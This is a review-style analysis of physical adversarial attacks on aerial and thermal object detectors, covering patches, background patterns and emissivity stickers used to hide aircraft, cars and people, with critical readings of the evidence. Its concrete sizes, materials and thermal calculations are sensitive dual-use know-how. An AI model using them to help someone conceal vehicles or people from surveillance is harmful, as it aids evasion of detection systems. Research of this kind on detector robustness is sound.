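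During training, the detector learns to use the pixels around an object. Aircraft usually stand on concrete and cars on roads, so the surroundings help to distinguish a small, blurred vehicle from a roof or a container. An attacker can exploit this by filling the surroundings with colours and shapes that lower the detector's score.

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) describes an early version of this attack. Its patches are at least a fifth of the largest object's side length away from any object, and one patch can disrupt the detection of several objects if it is close enough to them. Adhikari and colleagues' patch beside the aircraft also had some effect, lowering AP to 83.3%, whereas noise left it at 99.0%. This experiment changed the pixels and the score fell, which is better evidence than the attention maps in some papers, because a map only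 suggests which pixels influenced a score.

The effect was much weaker than that of the same-sized patch on the aircraft, so a pattern around the target usually needs more area. For a car, Du and colleagues, and later Woo and Lee, used either a 1.0 m² sheet on the roof or three strips on the ground, each 3.2 m long and 0.2 m wide, with a total area of 1.9 m². The strips reduced the average objectness score by 85.5% in Woo and Lee's edited images, but the roof patch was more reliable in filmed tests. A practical advantage of the strips is that the driver can lay them in the parking space before driving into it.

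### A pattern beneath the aircraft

Contextual Background Attack (CBA), by Lian and colleagues, puts the aircraft on top of the pattern. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), the conference version of the work, bases this design on three observations: a target's surroundings affect aerial detectors, larger patterns work better, and patterns closer to the target work better. A sheet under the aircraft can be large and touch its outline on every side while leaving the aircraft uncovered.

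To make the sheet, Lian and colleagues photograph a model aircraft, separate its outline from the background, and optimise only the background pixels. They paste the result near the aircraft in the training images, so that each image contains both the original aircraft and the one inside the patch, and they lower the scores of both. Pasting it over the original would cover parts of that aircraft, because aircraft differ in shape and are photographed from different angles.

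Lian and colleagues trained the detectors on DOTA and the patterns on RSOD. The table compares CBA with an earlier method, the patches from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*. In each case, the attacker computed the pattern on the detector under test. AP comes from edited images, with clean images counted as 100%. Confidence is the average for 18 model aircraft, with anything below 0.2 counted as zero.

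| Detector | AP, earlier patch on aircraft | AP, earlier patch nearby | AP, CBA nearby | Model confidence, no patch | Model confidence, earlier patch on aircraft | Model confidence, CBA beneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 22.0% | 44.6% | 39.7% | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.6% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.264 |
| YOLOv3 | 59.2% | 64.5% | 75.4% | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.014 |
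| Swin Transformer | 70.7% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.022 |

CBA appeared much more effective with model aircraft than in edited images. In the edited images, it was the strongest of four attacks against only one of ten detectors. With the models, ten detectors failed to find any aircraft. The likely reason is that the edited images tested the pattern in the wrong place. They put it near the aircraft, and the picture of an aircraft took up part of the patch, whereas the model aircraft stood directly on the pattern.

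Lian and colleagues also gave the earlier patches the same position and size as their own, but these had little effect on the detector. The sheet's size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

But the models were at a scale of 1:400, at which a 15 m fighter would be less than 4 cm long and an office printer can easily produce the sheet. A full-size sheet needs 160,000 times the area. If it matches the fighter's bounding box, it measures 150 m², a hundred times the area of Adhikari and colleagues' small patch. It also has to stay flat and clean, and it stops working when the aircraft leaves. The pattern worked equally well when the researchers photographed the models under different lights and from different angles, but they did not test it on a real aircraft from the air.

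*Fooling Aerial Detectors by Background Attack via Dual-Adversarial-Induced Error Identification* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to train a pattern that lies beneath its target. The method, BADEI, uses a mask of each object's outline to fill in the adversarial background around the object without changing the object's own pixels. The pattern therefore never covers any part of the object during training, which matches its intended use.

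BADEI's loss also has two aims, to lower the scores of real objects and to raise the scores of false ones in the background, so that the detector both misses aircraft and reports aircraft that do not exist. Wang and colleagues tested several detectors on DOTA and RSOD and report stronger attacks than earlier methods produced, both in edited images and in physical tests. Chen and Chu describe the validation as mainly digital.

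The false objects should lower AP further, but they are less obviously useful to someone trying to hide. A group of false aircraft on an otherwise empty apron would draw the operator's attention to the place where the real aircraft stands. This part of the attack makes more sense if the aim is to waste the operator's time.

Because large backgrounds are a drawback for the attacker, some researchers also optimise their area. Woo and Lee describe a 2025 method by Li and colleagues for making physical background patches, which uses Pareto-efficient optimisation to balance attack strength against patch area. A design is Pareto-efficient if no other design is better in one respect without being worse in the other. For example, among Adhikari and colleagues' on-target patches, the 1% patch is smaller and the 4% patch is stronger, so an attacker could reasonably choose either. Their pair of smaller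 patches covers 1.1% of the box in total and works no better than the single 1% patch, so there is no reason to choose it on these two measures. Li and colleagues' method gives the attacker a set of sensible compromises between size and strength, but the patch still needs space around the object.

### Covering the whole surface

A flat patch may disappear from view when the camera moves to one side. Full camouflage avoids this by covering the vehicle's entire visible surface, but it requires a much larger pattern and a complete repaint or wrap. It is also harder to simulate. The program can no longer rotate a flat picture and paste it into an image, because the pattern bends around the bodywork and each panel receives different light.

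*Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection via Physics-Driven Rendering* (2025), from Harbin Institute of Technology, uses a differentiable renderer to choose the colours on a vehicle's surface. A renderer calculates how a 3-D object would look to a camera. "Differentiable" means that the program can also work backwards from the detector's score, through the rendered image, to each point on the surface. It can then adjust the colours by gradient descent, as it would for a flat patch.

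The Harbin renderer simulates light reflected between surfaces, how the paint reflects light, and scattering in the air. The optimisation then uses images at several distances and keeps the effect consistent between video frames. Consistency matters because a drone films the same vehicle repeatedly, and hiding it in one frame is of little use if the detector finds it in the next.

The researchers report a temporal attack success rate of 84.5% for vehicles filmed by drones. Against several detectors not used to compute the pattern, AP was on average 18.4% lower than with earlier methods, and the attack success rate was 70.4% higher. They tested both digital scenes and physical objects. The figures combine the effects of a better renderer, training at several distances and complete coverage, so they do not show how much the extra area contributed.

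### Strength against visibility

Patches computed only to lower a detector's score are often brightly coloured and look nothing like the object beneath them, so anyone who inspects the image may notice them. Adhikari and colleagues tried to make patches less noticeable by adding a penalty for colourfulness to the loss. The duller patch was much less effective than the colourful one of the same size, which suggests that much of a patch's effect comes from its strong colours.

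Deng and colleagues give the pattern an ordinary appearance instead. Their program transfers the texture of rust onto the patch while lowering the detector's score. It first identifies the parts of the object that influence detection most, and covers only those up to a chosen size. They measured visibility with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in two images and gives identical images a score of 1. These are their results on everyday ground-level images:

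| Patch area | 6.0% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 40.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 7.7% | 61.5% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| SSIM | 0.985 | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.897 | 0.854 | 0.812 |

Enlarging the patch from 6.0% to 13.5% of the area takes it from nearly useless to successful in almost every image. Tripling the area after that improves success little but makes the patch more visible. Printed versions covering 13.5% succeeded in 70.6% of indoor tests and 65.3% of outdoor ones. An earlier sticker attack had similar success, at 72.7% indoors and 56.7% outdoors, but it needed 24.0% of the area and had an SSIM of 0.558, compared with 0.861 for the rust patch.

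On the overhead images of NWPU VHR-10, the rust-style attack succeeded in 78.2% of cases with an SSIM of 0.926, but this result comes from edited images. The printed tests were at ground level, so they do not show that the rust pattern would work when photographed from above.

SSIM is also a limited measure of whether a person would notice anything. It falls as the patch grows, so a good score may partly reflect a small patch. It also doesn't measure whether the pattern suits the object. For example, rust is believable on an old truck or a cargo ship, but a large patch of it on an airliner would look alarming.

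How much the attacker needs to disguise the pattern depends on the image's resolution. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a 1.5 m² sheet on the fighter covers only about 17 pixels. A person could easily miss it whatever its colour, but that may also be too few pixels for the pattern to fool the detector. In a sharp drone image, the pattern is more likely to work but also easier for a person to see.

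Background patterns most need disguising because they cover so much ground. In *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues add two constraints to the optimisation, one that matches the style of the nearby ground and another that keeps the pattern similar to the background as a whole. On an airfield, both constraints would favour a pattern close to plain concrete, so the program could use fewer of the strong colours that made Adhikari and colleagues' patch effective.

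## Do the patterns still work when printed and filmed from the air?

Printed patterns worked on a few cars filmed from low altitude. Du and colleagues printed full-size patches, filmed them from 40 and 60 m, and cut a detector's confidence in the cars by between 25% and 80%. Hartnett and colleagues filmed mostly from 120 m and found no effect. The two teams' test conditions differed greatly in how much they favored the patches. Neither team filmed a sheet with a random pattern, which would have shown how much of any effect came from just covering part of the car.

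### A street and a car park

Du and colleagues fine-tuned a YOLOv3 network on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. The network's mAP on that collection was only 50%, but in the paper's examples it gives cars without patches scores above 0.9. They chose two sites: a side street seen from a tenth floor, about 40 m up, and a car park with roughly 400 spaces, photographed from a drone at 60 m. They computed a separate pattern for each site from photographs of it. This favours the attacker because it assumes they know in advance where the car will stand and roughly where the camera will be.

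The researchers printed the roof patches on A0 coated paper (1189 by 841 mm). In the street, they also laid printed strips on the ground around the cars, but the cars in the car park stood too close together for this. They filmed three cars with and without the patterns. The table gives the objectness score ratio, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Site, pattern and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
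|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof, moving through sun and shade | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Street, roof, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Street, roof, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Street, strips, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, roof, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, roof, parked in shade | – | – | 0.208 |

The detector may still find a car when the ratio falls. If it discards boxes below 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 is missed on average only when the ratio is below about 0.56. The roof patches on the street bring the ratio well below that. The white car in the car park would still score about 0.67, so the detector would usually find it. The grey car there would score about 0.46, close enough to the threshold that the result could change from frame to frame.

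In the street, the roof patches worked better than the strips on both cars under the same conditions, parked in the sun. In edited images of the same street, the strips worked better, reducing the objectness score by 81.4%, compared with 71.2% for the roof patch.

### Pattern or plain covering?

Du and colleagues did test random patterns in edited images, and the results give a rough idea of how a printed one might have performed. Subtracting the average reduction from 1 gives the share of the score that remained. This share is similar to the filmed ratio, although it averages over many cars and the filmed ratio averages over frames of a single car.

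| Site and pattern | Random, edited | Optimised, edited | Optimised, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Street, strips | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, roof | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

The roof patch on the street worked slightly better when printed and filmed than when edited into images, with its six filmed ratios averaging 0.27. It also did far better than random pixels, so covering the roof is unlikely to explain the effect.

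By contrast, three results from the car park give no good evidence that the computed pattern contributed anything. Random pixels pasted on a car roof in edited images left 49% of the score, while the printed, optimised patch left 51% on the grey car and 75% on the white one. The printed strips around the white car left 75%, against 78% for random strips in edited images. The pattern may still have contributed, since a printed random sheet might also have performed worse than its edited version. Only a filmed control can settle this, and it would have needed just one more sheet of paper per car.

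The samples are also smaller than they look. The street films contain 4,699 frames with patterns, which is about three minutes at 25 frames per second, and another 21 seconds without patterns. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the test is better treated as three cars than as thousands of observations. In the car park, the blue car stood in shade and the other two in sun, so the effects of paint and light cannot be separated. The blue car also scored lower than the others before it had a patch.

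The footage from Du and colleagues isn't enough to support their conclusion that such attacks threaten networks that process satellite imagery. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, the roof sheet would cover about 4 × 3 pixels, and the 20 cm strips would be narrower than one pixel. The light would also have to cross the whole atmosphere instead of 60 m of air. The artificial weather in their edited images doesn't reproduce the effects of that distance.

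### A second paper with the same films

Woo and Lee also publish a table of filmed results, but it should not count as a second field experiment. All eleven ratios are identical to those of Du and colleagues, and the frame totals for both sites match. Woo and Lee credit Du and colleagues in the table's caption, but the surrounding text describes the filming as if it were part of the new work. Shrestha and colleagues, in their work on printed decals, already cite Woo and Lee's paper as one of two studies that agree with their own weak physical result.

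For the new edited-image results, Woo and Lee computed fresh patterns for the street and compared the roof patch with three strips around the car and with two strips along its sides. They made each pattern once with ordinary changes of size, angle and colour, and once with simulated weather added. The mAP on clean images was 56.2%. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Arrangement | mAP, random | mAP, no weather | mAP, weather | Score cut, random | Score cut, no weather | Score cut, weather |
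|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 29.1 | 72.6 | 53.8 |
| Three strips | 27.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 20.7 | 85.5 | 79.4 |
| Two side strips | 39.7 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 66.5 |

Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather does not help and may do harm. Their conclusion follows if the measure is the reduction in objectness, because the weather versions did worse on it in all three arrangements. But those versions did better on mAP in all three, and both results were the same when the test images also contained simulated weather.

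The two measures can disagree because mAP also counts false and badly fitting boxes. An attacker who wants the detector's output to be wrong might reasonably prefer the patterns with the lower mAP. The patterns made without simulated weather did better on Du and colleagues' precision curves, so it remains unclear which patterns work better. They printed only the patterns made without simulated weather and filmed them in sun and shade, so they did not test whether simulating rain and fog helps in real weather.

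Woo and Lee also attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the optimised patterns, not to covering the car. The drop in objectness supports this, but the drop in mAP supports it much less. A random sheet on the roof cut mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, a loss of 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised roof patch. Even random strips beside the car cut it to 27.3%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* omits random patterns from its tests of patches beside aircraft because these patches cover nothing. That reasoning looks mistaken for cars, although noise beside aircraft had almost no effect in Adhikari and colleagues' tests.

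Woo and Lee tested the three strips with different weights on total variation, the penalty that smooths the pattern. Without the penalty, the strips reduced objectness by 33.2%. The reduction rose to 80.8% at a weight of 1.0 and was 79.4% at 2.5, but fell to 47.2% at 40. The test used no printer or camera, so the poor result without smoothing must have another cause. A likely one is that the software shrinks the patched image before detection, which averages away fine detail much as a distant camera does.

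At a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour but still worked more than twice as well as strips of random pixels. A plain coloured sheet may therefore be a tougher comparison than random pixels, so a careful field test would film both.

### Model aircraft and toy trucks

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* describes two physical tests, neither with a real aircraft. In the first, the researchers photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in images from a public collection. This test includes colour errors from the printer and camera, but the light, distance and blur around the aircraft come from the original image. The detectors' confidence fell sharply, in the strongest attack from nearly 1 to 0. The second test used the model aircraft mentioned earlier, and the paper shows sample detections from it but gives no overall success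 rate.

The researchers used a coarse pattern of 50 × 50 pixels because they expected a simple design to lose less in printing. In edited images, it was about as strong as a 150 × 150 pattern against most detectors. Against Swin Transformer it was clearly better, with an AP of 73.6% compared with 86.5% for the finer pattern. They also tested random noise on the aircraft, which left AP at about 95% for the YOLO detectors but at only 75.7% for SSD. The effect of simply covering an object therefore depends on the detector as well as the object, so each detector needs its own control.

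In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) prepared a patch for printing but did not print it. All their results come from edited drone photographs, and they leave physical tests to future work. (This Shrestha is not the one who studied decals.)

They darken the patch and shift its colours at random in every round so that the design does not depend on one particular printer, an unusual alternative to penalising colours that ink cannot reproduce. Their patch cut a small YOLOv5 detector's mAP for cars from 0.87 to 0.27, while a random patch cut it to 0.70. For trucks, their patch cut mAP from 0.46 to 0.03, but a random patch cut it to 0.14, a drop about three quarters as large.

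The patch covered 30% of each object's box. On a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, seen from directly above, that is 2.4 m², more than twice the area of Du and colleagues' roof sheet. When the patch covered 20% of the box, the success rate on cars fell from 78% to 41%.

A newer test with printed patterns is the one that Shrestha and colleagues ran in 2026 on die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each model with and without its decal from the same position, so that light and exposure matched. Models are a fair substitute as far as size in the image goes. An object of length L at distance d appears

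length in pixels = f · L / d

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If L and d shrink by the same factor, the result does not change, so a 1:50 model seen from 1.2 m fills as many pixels as the real vehicle seen from 60 m. Haze and outdoor light are of course missing.

None of the printed decals worked, so the researchers could only calculate an upper limit on the true success rate, which they put at 13.3%. If they used the customary 95% confidence level, that limit corresponds to 21 trials. Their simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, and at that rate 21 trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time. The result therefore suggests, but does not show, that printing destroyed the attack. It is also weak evidence about detectors, because the decals had barely beaten an ordinary decal against them even in simulation, and a test of 21 photographs could easily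 miss such a small effect.

### Why the Jeep stayed visible

Hartnett and colleagues' test is the hardest for the attacker. They computed their patches on satellite, aircraft and low-altitude drone images from other places, then tested them in flights over a desert property. They optimised seven of the eight patches without randomly varying size, angle or light. Any of these conditions could have caused the poor result. The desert was not the cause, because a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage worked.

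The patches also had different purposes. Du and colleagues lowered the objectness score to hide cars, whereas Hartnett and colleagues increased the detector's total error in any way they could, which mostly produced false alarms. On the low-altitude images, one edited patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.14 while average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so the detector still found nearly as many vehicles. It is therefore not very surprising that a Jeep stayed visible under such a patch, but the printed patches did not produce false alarms either, so they failed to have their intended effect.

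Height probably explains much of this. The physical patches of Zhang and colleagues and the edited patches that Sun and colleagues tested were also much weaker at the greatest heights. Filming the roof sheets from several heights over the same car park would test this directly.

### From the file to the film

Printing changes the colours. When Shrestha and colleagues printed a colour chart, the median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. Patches still seem to work despite these large errors. The photographed patches in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* were still effective, Hartnett and colleagues' prints still caused false alarms in close-up pictures, and the roof patch on the street worked as well printed as it did digitally.

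Placement matters more for strips than for a sheet taped to the roof, which moves with the car. When software edits an image, it puts each strip at exactly the intended distance from the car's bounding box. Du and colleagues varied the size and angle of the pattern during optimisation but list no sideways shifts. If a driver stops 20 cm too far to one side, which is the full width of a strip, the car covers some of the pattern or leaves a gap. Woo and Lee give much the same explanation for the strips' poor performance on film.

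A slanted view can also hide a strip behind the car. From 20 degrees off vertical, a car 1.5 m tall hides about 55 cm of the ground on its far side, enough to cover a 20 cm strip lying close to the wheels. This could well have happened with the street camera, which looked down from a building. In the edited images, the software drew all three strips in full. The roof sheet stays visible from either side, although it looks narrower.

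Even without such obstructions, one pattern has to serve many views, which weakens it. Shrestha and colleagues measured this effect on a segmentation network, using 24 overhead images. A patch computed for one image alone made the network lose 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single patch computed for all vehicles and views caused a loss of 6.5%, which fell to 3.0% when the patch was restricted to a printable design. An attacker in the field never knows the exact image in advance, so results from patches fitted to a single picture are weak evidence of what a printed sheet can do. Du and colleagues' patches fall between these cases, since they had to work on many cars but at one site.

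In the street, the grey car's ratio was almost the same in sun and shade, and the white car's was better in shade. This is surprising because moving a pale surface from sun into shade can easily change its brightness by more than the small shifts that Du and colleagues used during optimisation. In the car park, the two weak roof results both came from sunlit cars. Glare on the coated paper could have caused them, but so could the greater height or the different pattern.

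The roof patches worked slightly less well on moving cars. The grey car's ratio rose from about 0.25 when parked to 0.34 when moving, while the white car's ratio was almost the same moving as parked in the sun. In good light, motion blur smears the pattern by only about a centimetre, on a sheet more than a metre long. Blur from height is more serious because it also affects parked cars, and neither a slower car nor a shorter exposure reduces it.

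## Can a thermal imager be deceived from above?

The printed roof sheets from the car park would look like plain rectangles in a thermal image, so an attacker has to create the pattern with differences in temperature or emissivity. Researchers have done both, but mostly to hide people from ground-level cameras a few metres away, and there is little direct evidence from the air.

### What sets a pixel's brightness

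A surface sends its own thermal radiation towards the camera and also reflects radiation from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the power leaving each square metre is

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

Here ε is the surface's emissivity, T is its temperature and Tₛ is the temperature of whatever it reflects, both in kelvin. The Stefan-Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. The reflected fraction is 1 − ε because good emitters are equally good absorbers, and an opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb.

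Suppose a car roof is at 300 K (27 °C) under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at 250 K. If the roof is covered in paint with an emissivity of 0.90, it sends out about 436 W/m², nearly all of which it emits itself. If it is covered in a shiny metal film with an emissivity of 0.15, it sends out only 257 W/m², and almost three quarters of that is reflected sky radiation. A camera set to an emissivity of 1 would show the paint at 23 °C and the film at −14 °C, although both are at 27 °C. If the surroundings are also at 300 K, as they might be in a garage, both surfaces send out the same 459 W/m².

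These figures cover all wavelengths, but a typical thermal imager records only 8 to 14 micrometres. A clear sky is usually even colder in that band, so the contrast in the image can be greater.

### Heat the surface or change its emissivity

The formula gives the attacker two quantities to change, and its derivatives show how much each one achieves:

∂M/∂T = 4εσT³

∂M/∂ε = σ(T⁴ − Tₛ⁴)

For the painted roof, the first expression is 5.5 W/m² per degree. The second is 238 W/m² per unit of emissivity, so covering the paint with film removes 178 W/m². The attacker would have to cool the paint by nearly 40 degrees to get the same reduction. But the second expression falls to zero when the surface and its surroundings are at the same temperature, while the first does not depend on the surroundings.

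The next table applies the formula to the same two surfaces in other conditions.

| Condition | Paint, W/m² | Film, W/m² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof at 300 K, clear sky at 250 K | 436 | 257 | 178 |
| Bonnet over a hot engine at 330 K, same sky | 627 | 289 | 338 |
| Roof before dawn at 270 K, same sky | 293 | 233 | 60 |
| Roof at 300 K, low cloud at 290 K | 454 | 410 | 44 |
| Roof and surroundings at 300 K | 459 | 459 | 0 |

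The film's brightness depends mostly on the sky, while the paint's brightness depends mostly on the temperature of the metal underneath. Engine heat and sun on the bodywork therefore strengthen an emissivity pattern, and wind weakens it by bringing warm metal closer to air temperature. The pattern needs no power, and its edges stay sharp because they are the edges of the film.

A temperature pattern works under any sky but needs constant heating or cooling. A heated surface warms until it loses heat as fast as it gains it. It loses roughly 10 W/m² for each degree above the air temperature in still air, and roughly 30 W/m² in a 5 m/s breeze. Heating of 180 W/m² would therefore keep it about 18 degrees warmer than the air on a calm night, but only 6 degrees warmer in the breeze. Strong sun can supply several times that power to the whole roof and hide the pattern. Heat also spreads sideways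 through steel, which blurs the edges. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites these losses, along with flat batteries, as reasons to change emissivity instead.

Insulation needs no battery, but it can only block existing heat. On a person, it keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface, so the covered area looks dark. An empty parked car has no similar heat source under its roof. An insulated patch may also heat and cool faster than the metal around it, so it could look brighter than the metal in the afternoon and darker in the evening.

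### People filmed from a few metres away

The first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector used a hand-held board of small bulbs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, found that the warm spot around one bulb fades outwards in a bell curve. They then optimised only the positions of 22 such spots, which required choosing about a thousandth as many values as setting every pixel separately. In edited images, the spots cut AP by 64.1%, compared with 74.6% for the pixel-by-pixel pattern, but that pattern is hard to build out of heat.

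The team filmed people walking the same route with the bulb board, a blank board or nothing, in 20 indoor and outdoor scenes. The camera was 3 to 15 m away and up to 45 degrees to either side. The bulb board cut AP by 34.5% and the blank board by 14.9%. In both edited and filmed images, the bulbs lowered AP a little more than twice as much as a blank patch of the same size, which is good evidence that the pattern itself still worked when built with real bulbs. The board used up to 22 W, or about 180 W per square metre, so heating a roof panel 1.2 m square to the same degree would take around 260 W.

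Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, used insulation, which appears as an almost uniform dark area, so they only had to optimise its outline and position. Their program starts with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel on the person and adjusts these values to lower the detector's highest confidence score. One penalty pushes the values towards 0 or 1, and another gathers the covered pixels into a single piece that can be cut out. The penalties reduced the success rate in edited images from 100% to 93.6%.

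In video, the patch hid a standing person in 94.7% of frames when seen from the front at 4 m. The rate was 83.4% from 30 degrees to the side, 77.3% from 6 m and 76.7% when the person sat down. The patch's shape and position both clearly matter for a given picture. In edited images, the optimised shape succeeded 59.7% of the time in random places, and other shapes succeeded 54.2% of the time in the optimised place. Other shapes in random places never succeeded.

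But Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, checked the code and found that the method computes a new patch for each image. When they tested it on rendered cars, it succeeded 15.0% of the time, less than the 18.3% for random shapes. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own patch on pedestrians, and it succeeded 23.7% of the time, against 5.4% for a random patch. Rival teams may not have used the method as effectively as possible, but both results suggest that its high success rates depend on tailoring the patch to one person in one view.

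Two other attacks put warm and cold pads on the body and searched for good positions using only the detector's outputs. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) hid people more than 90% of the time from 1 and 2 m, but only about 34% of the time from farther away, up to 4 m. The camera had 160 × 120 pixels, and the pads lost their shape as the person shrank in the image. The attack also weakened when the camera moved to the side and some pads disappeared from view.

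Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, placed pads on the front, sides and back of the body. The attack succeeded every time from 3.8 m, but its success rate fell as low as 40.8% at greater distances. These results need some caution because the table lists an AP of 100% and an attack success rate of 86.4% for the same position, and a detector that misses most of the people should not have perfect AP.

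Once the pads covered enough of the body, optimising their positions made little difference in these two studies. With seven blocks of the size that Hu and colleagues filmed, the success rate in edited images was 49.2% with optimised positions and 44.6% with random ones. In the HOTCOLD tests, seven large patches reached 89.9% when optimised and 88.4% when placed at random without overlapping.

Contrast matters much more. When Hu and colleagues varied the blocks' brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack's success rate peaked at 73.9% for nearly black blocks and fell to 28.1% at 0.7, about the brightness of the people. A pattern on a vehicle would likewise become less effective whenever changes in cloud or temperature brought its brightness close to that of the bodywork.

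Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, optimised one arrangement of curved cold pads for every person in the dataset, which is harder and more realistic than fitting a patch to each picture. The pads hid people in every test at 4.8 to 6.0 m and in 85.3% of cases at 8.4 m. The paper gives an overall rate of 92.6%, although the rates for its seven distances average 95%. In edited images, the success rate against the same detector was only 62.4%. It was 20.2% against DETR, a transformer detector that relates distant parts of the image more directly.

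The physical attack did much better than its edited version, but the pattern may not be the only reason. The pads were inside a transparent raincoat, and plastic can also block body heat. Checking this would require a control test with the raincoat alone, which the paper does not report.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. They built a 3-D model of clothing from thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and out, because the same clothes looked different each time. They then optimised the positions and angles of insulating squares for views from all around the person. Clothing with optimised squares worked about three times as often as clothing with randomly placed ones.

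| Method | Camera distance | Filmed result | Filmed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | 3–15 m | AP down 34.5% | Blank board: AP down 14.9% |
| Insulating patch | 4–6 m | 94.7% hidden at 4 m, 77.3% at 6 m | None reported |
| HOTCOLD pads | Up to 4 m | Over 90% hidden at 1–2 m, about 34% beyond | None reported |
| Infrared blocks | 3.8–8.6 m | 40.8% to 100% hidden | None reported |
| Universal cold pads | 4.8–8.4 m | 85.3% to 100% hidden | None reported |
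| 3-D modelled clothing | Several views | 80.1% hidden indoors, 76.9% outdoors | Random squares: 26.5% and 23.0% |

The bulbs and the clothing are therefore the best evidence that optimisation helps in filmed tests. The other results show that people can evade a detector, but part of the effect may come from covering a warm torso with something cold.

### Patterns that change emissivity

Chen and colleagues made their patch from areas of low and normal emissivity. Their program starts with random grey values, averages them into a coarse grid and gradually forces each cell to one of the two levels. They aim to make the person's features inside the network resemble the background rather than a person. The printed formula appears to favour the opposite on both counts, so it probably contains a sign error or uses an unusual definition of similarity.

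At distances of 2 to 8 m, a fixed patch hid people in 94.5% of indoor tests and 82.4% of tests against vegetation, but in only 52.8% of tests in front of buildings. The team then optimised a separate pattern for each outdoor setting. The vegetation pattern succeeded in 91.2% of tests against vegetation and 31.0% in front of buildings, while the building pattern succeeded in 80.4% in front of buildings and 68.6% against vegetation. This dependence on background matters for vehicles, because a drone may see the same truck against grass, gravel and asphalt within a minute.

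Chen and colleagues built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes electrically, so that it can switch between patterns. With the right pattern for each setting, the panel hid people in 82.4% of vegetation tests and 56.3% of city tests. Those rates are hardly better than the original fixed patch achieved without switching, which contradicts their description of the step from software to hardware as lossless. The panel has a coarser grid than the fixed patches and can change emissivity by only 0.32, and either limit could explain the result.

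Zhu and colleagues' 2024 car stickers are closer to the aerial problem. They were made of metal film with an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the bodywork. The researchers took thermal images of a car with its engine running and wrapped them around a 3-D model, because a warm bonnet and a cool door look very different. A program then optimised the outlines of five stickers on the door, roof, bonnet and rear while rendering the car from many directions. It also varied the stickers' brightness, position and cut edges to allow for errors in making and applying them.

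Faster R-CNN missed two real cars in 91.5% of cases when they carried the stickers, 6.2% when they carried stickers with random shapes, and 0.7% when they were unmodified. This is the strongest physical result for a vehicle, and covering the paint clearly does not explain it. In rendered images, the stickers also worked against six other detectors, with success rates of 73.4% to 95.8%, but some of those detectors were weak to begin with. YOLOv3 missed a quarter of the unmodified cars and half of those with random stickers.

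The design covers all horizontal directions and every angle from level to straight down. But the 91.5% is an average over angles, distances and scenes, so it does not show how well the stickers work from directly overhead, where the camera cannot see the ones on the door and rear. Zhu and colleagues also trained the detector on street and highway images, and a network trained on drone images might recognise a car by different features.

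### From the pavement to the air

Chen and Chu's review of aerial detection uses the bulb study to illustrate how an attacker might hide targets from an airborne infrared system. The same physics and the same basic weakness of the networks apply from the air, but the success rates probably do not, because people held the bulb board upright in front of a camera no more than 15 m away.

The most obvious difference is the target's size in the image. The studies of bulbs, warm and cold pads, and universal patches all excluded people less than 120 pixels tall from their main image collection. At that limit, each pixel covers about 1.5 cm of a person 1.75 m tall. The thermal camera in the earlier example would have to fly at about 13 m to record that much detail. At 60 m, a person's shoulders span about 7 pixels and a car covers about 66 × 26 pixels.

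Coarse patterns suit such small targets better. Chen and colleagues found that a grid of 8 × 6 cells worked better in edited images than one of 11 × 9. On a 1.2 m roof panel seen from 60 m, each cell of the coarser grid would still be two or three pixels wide and high, but at 300 m the cells blend into a single grey patch.

Body temperature is also much steadier than a car's. The cold pads in these studies stay at about 24 °C, which makes them darker than a warm body. On a car roof at 5 °C before dawn, the same pads would look bright instead of dark. Insulation might not show up at all on a roof with no heat behind it.

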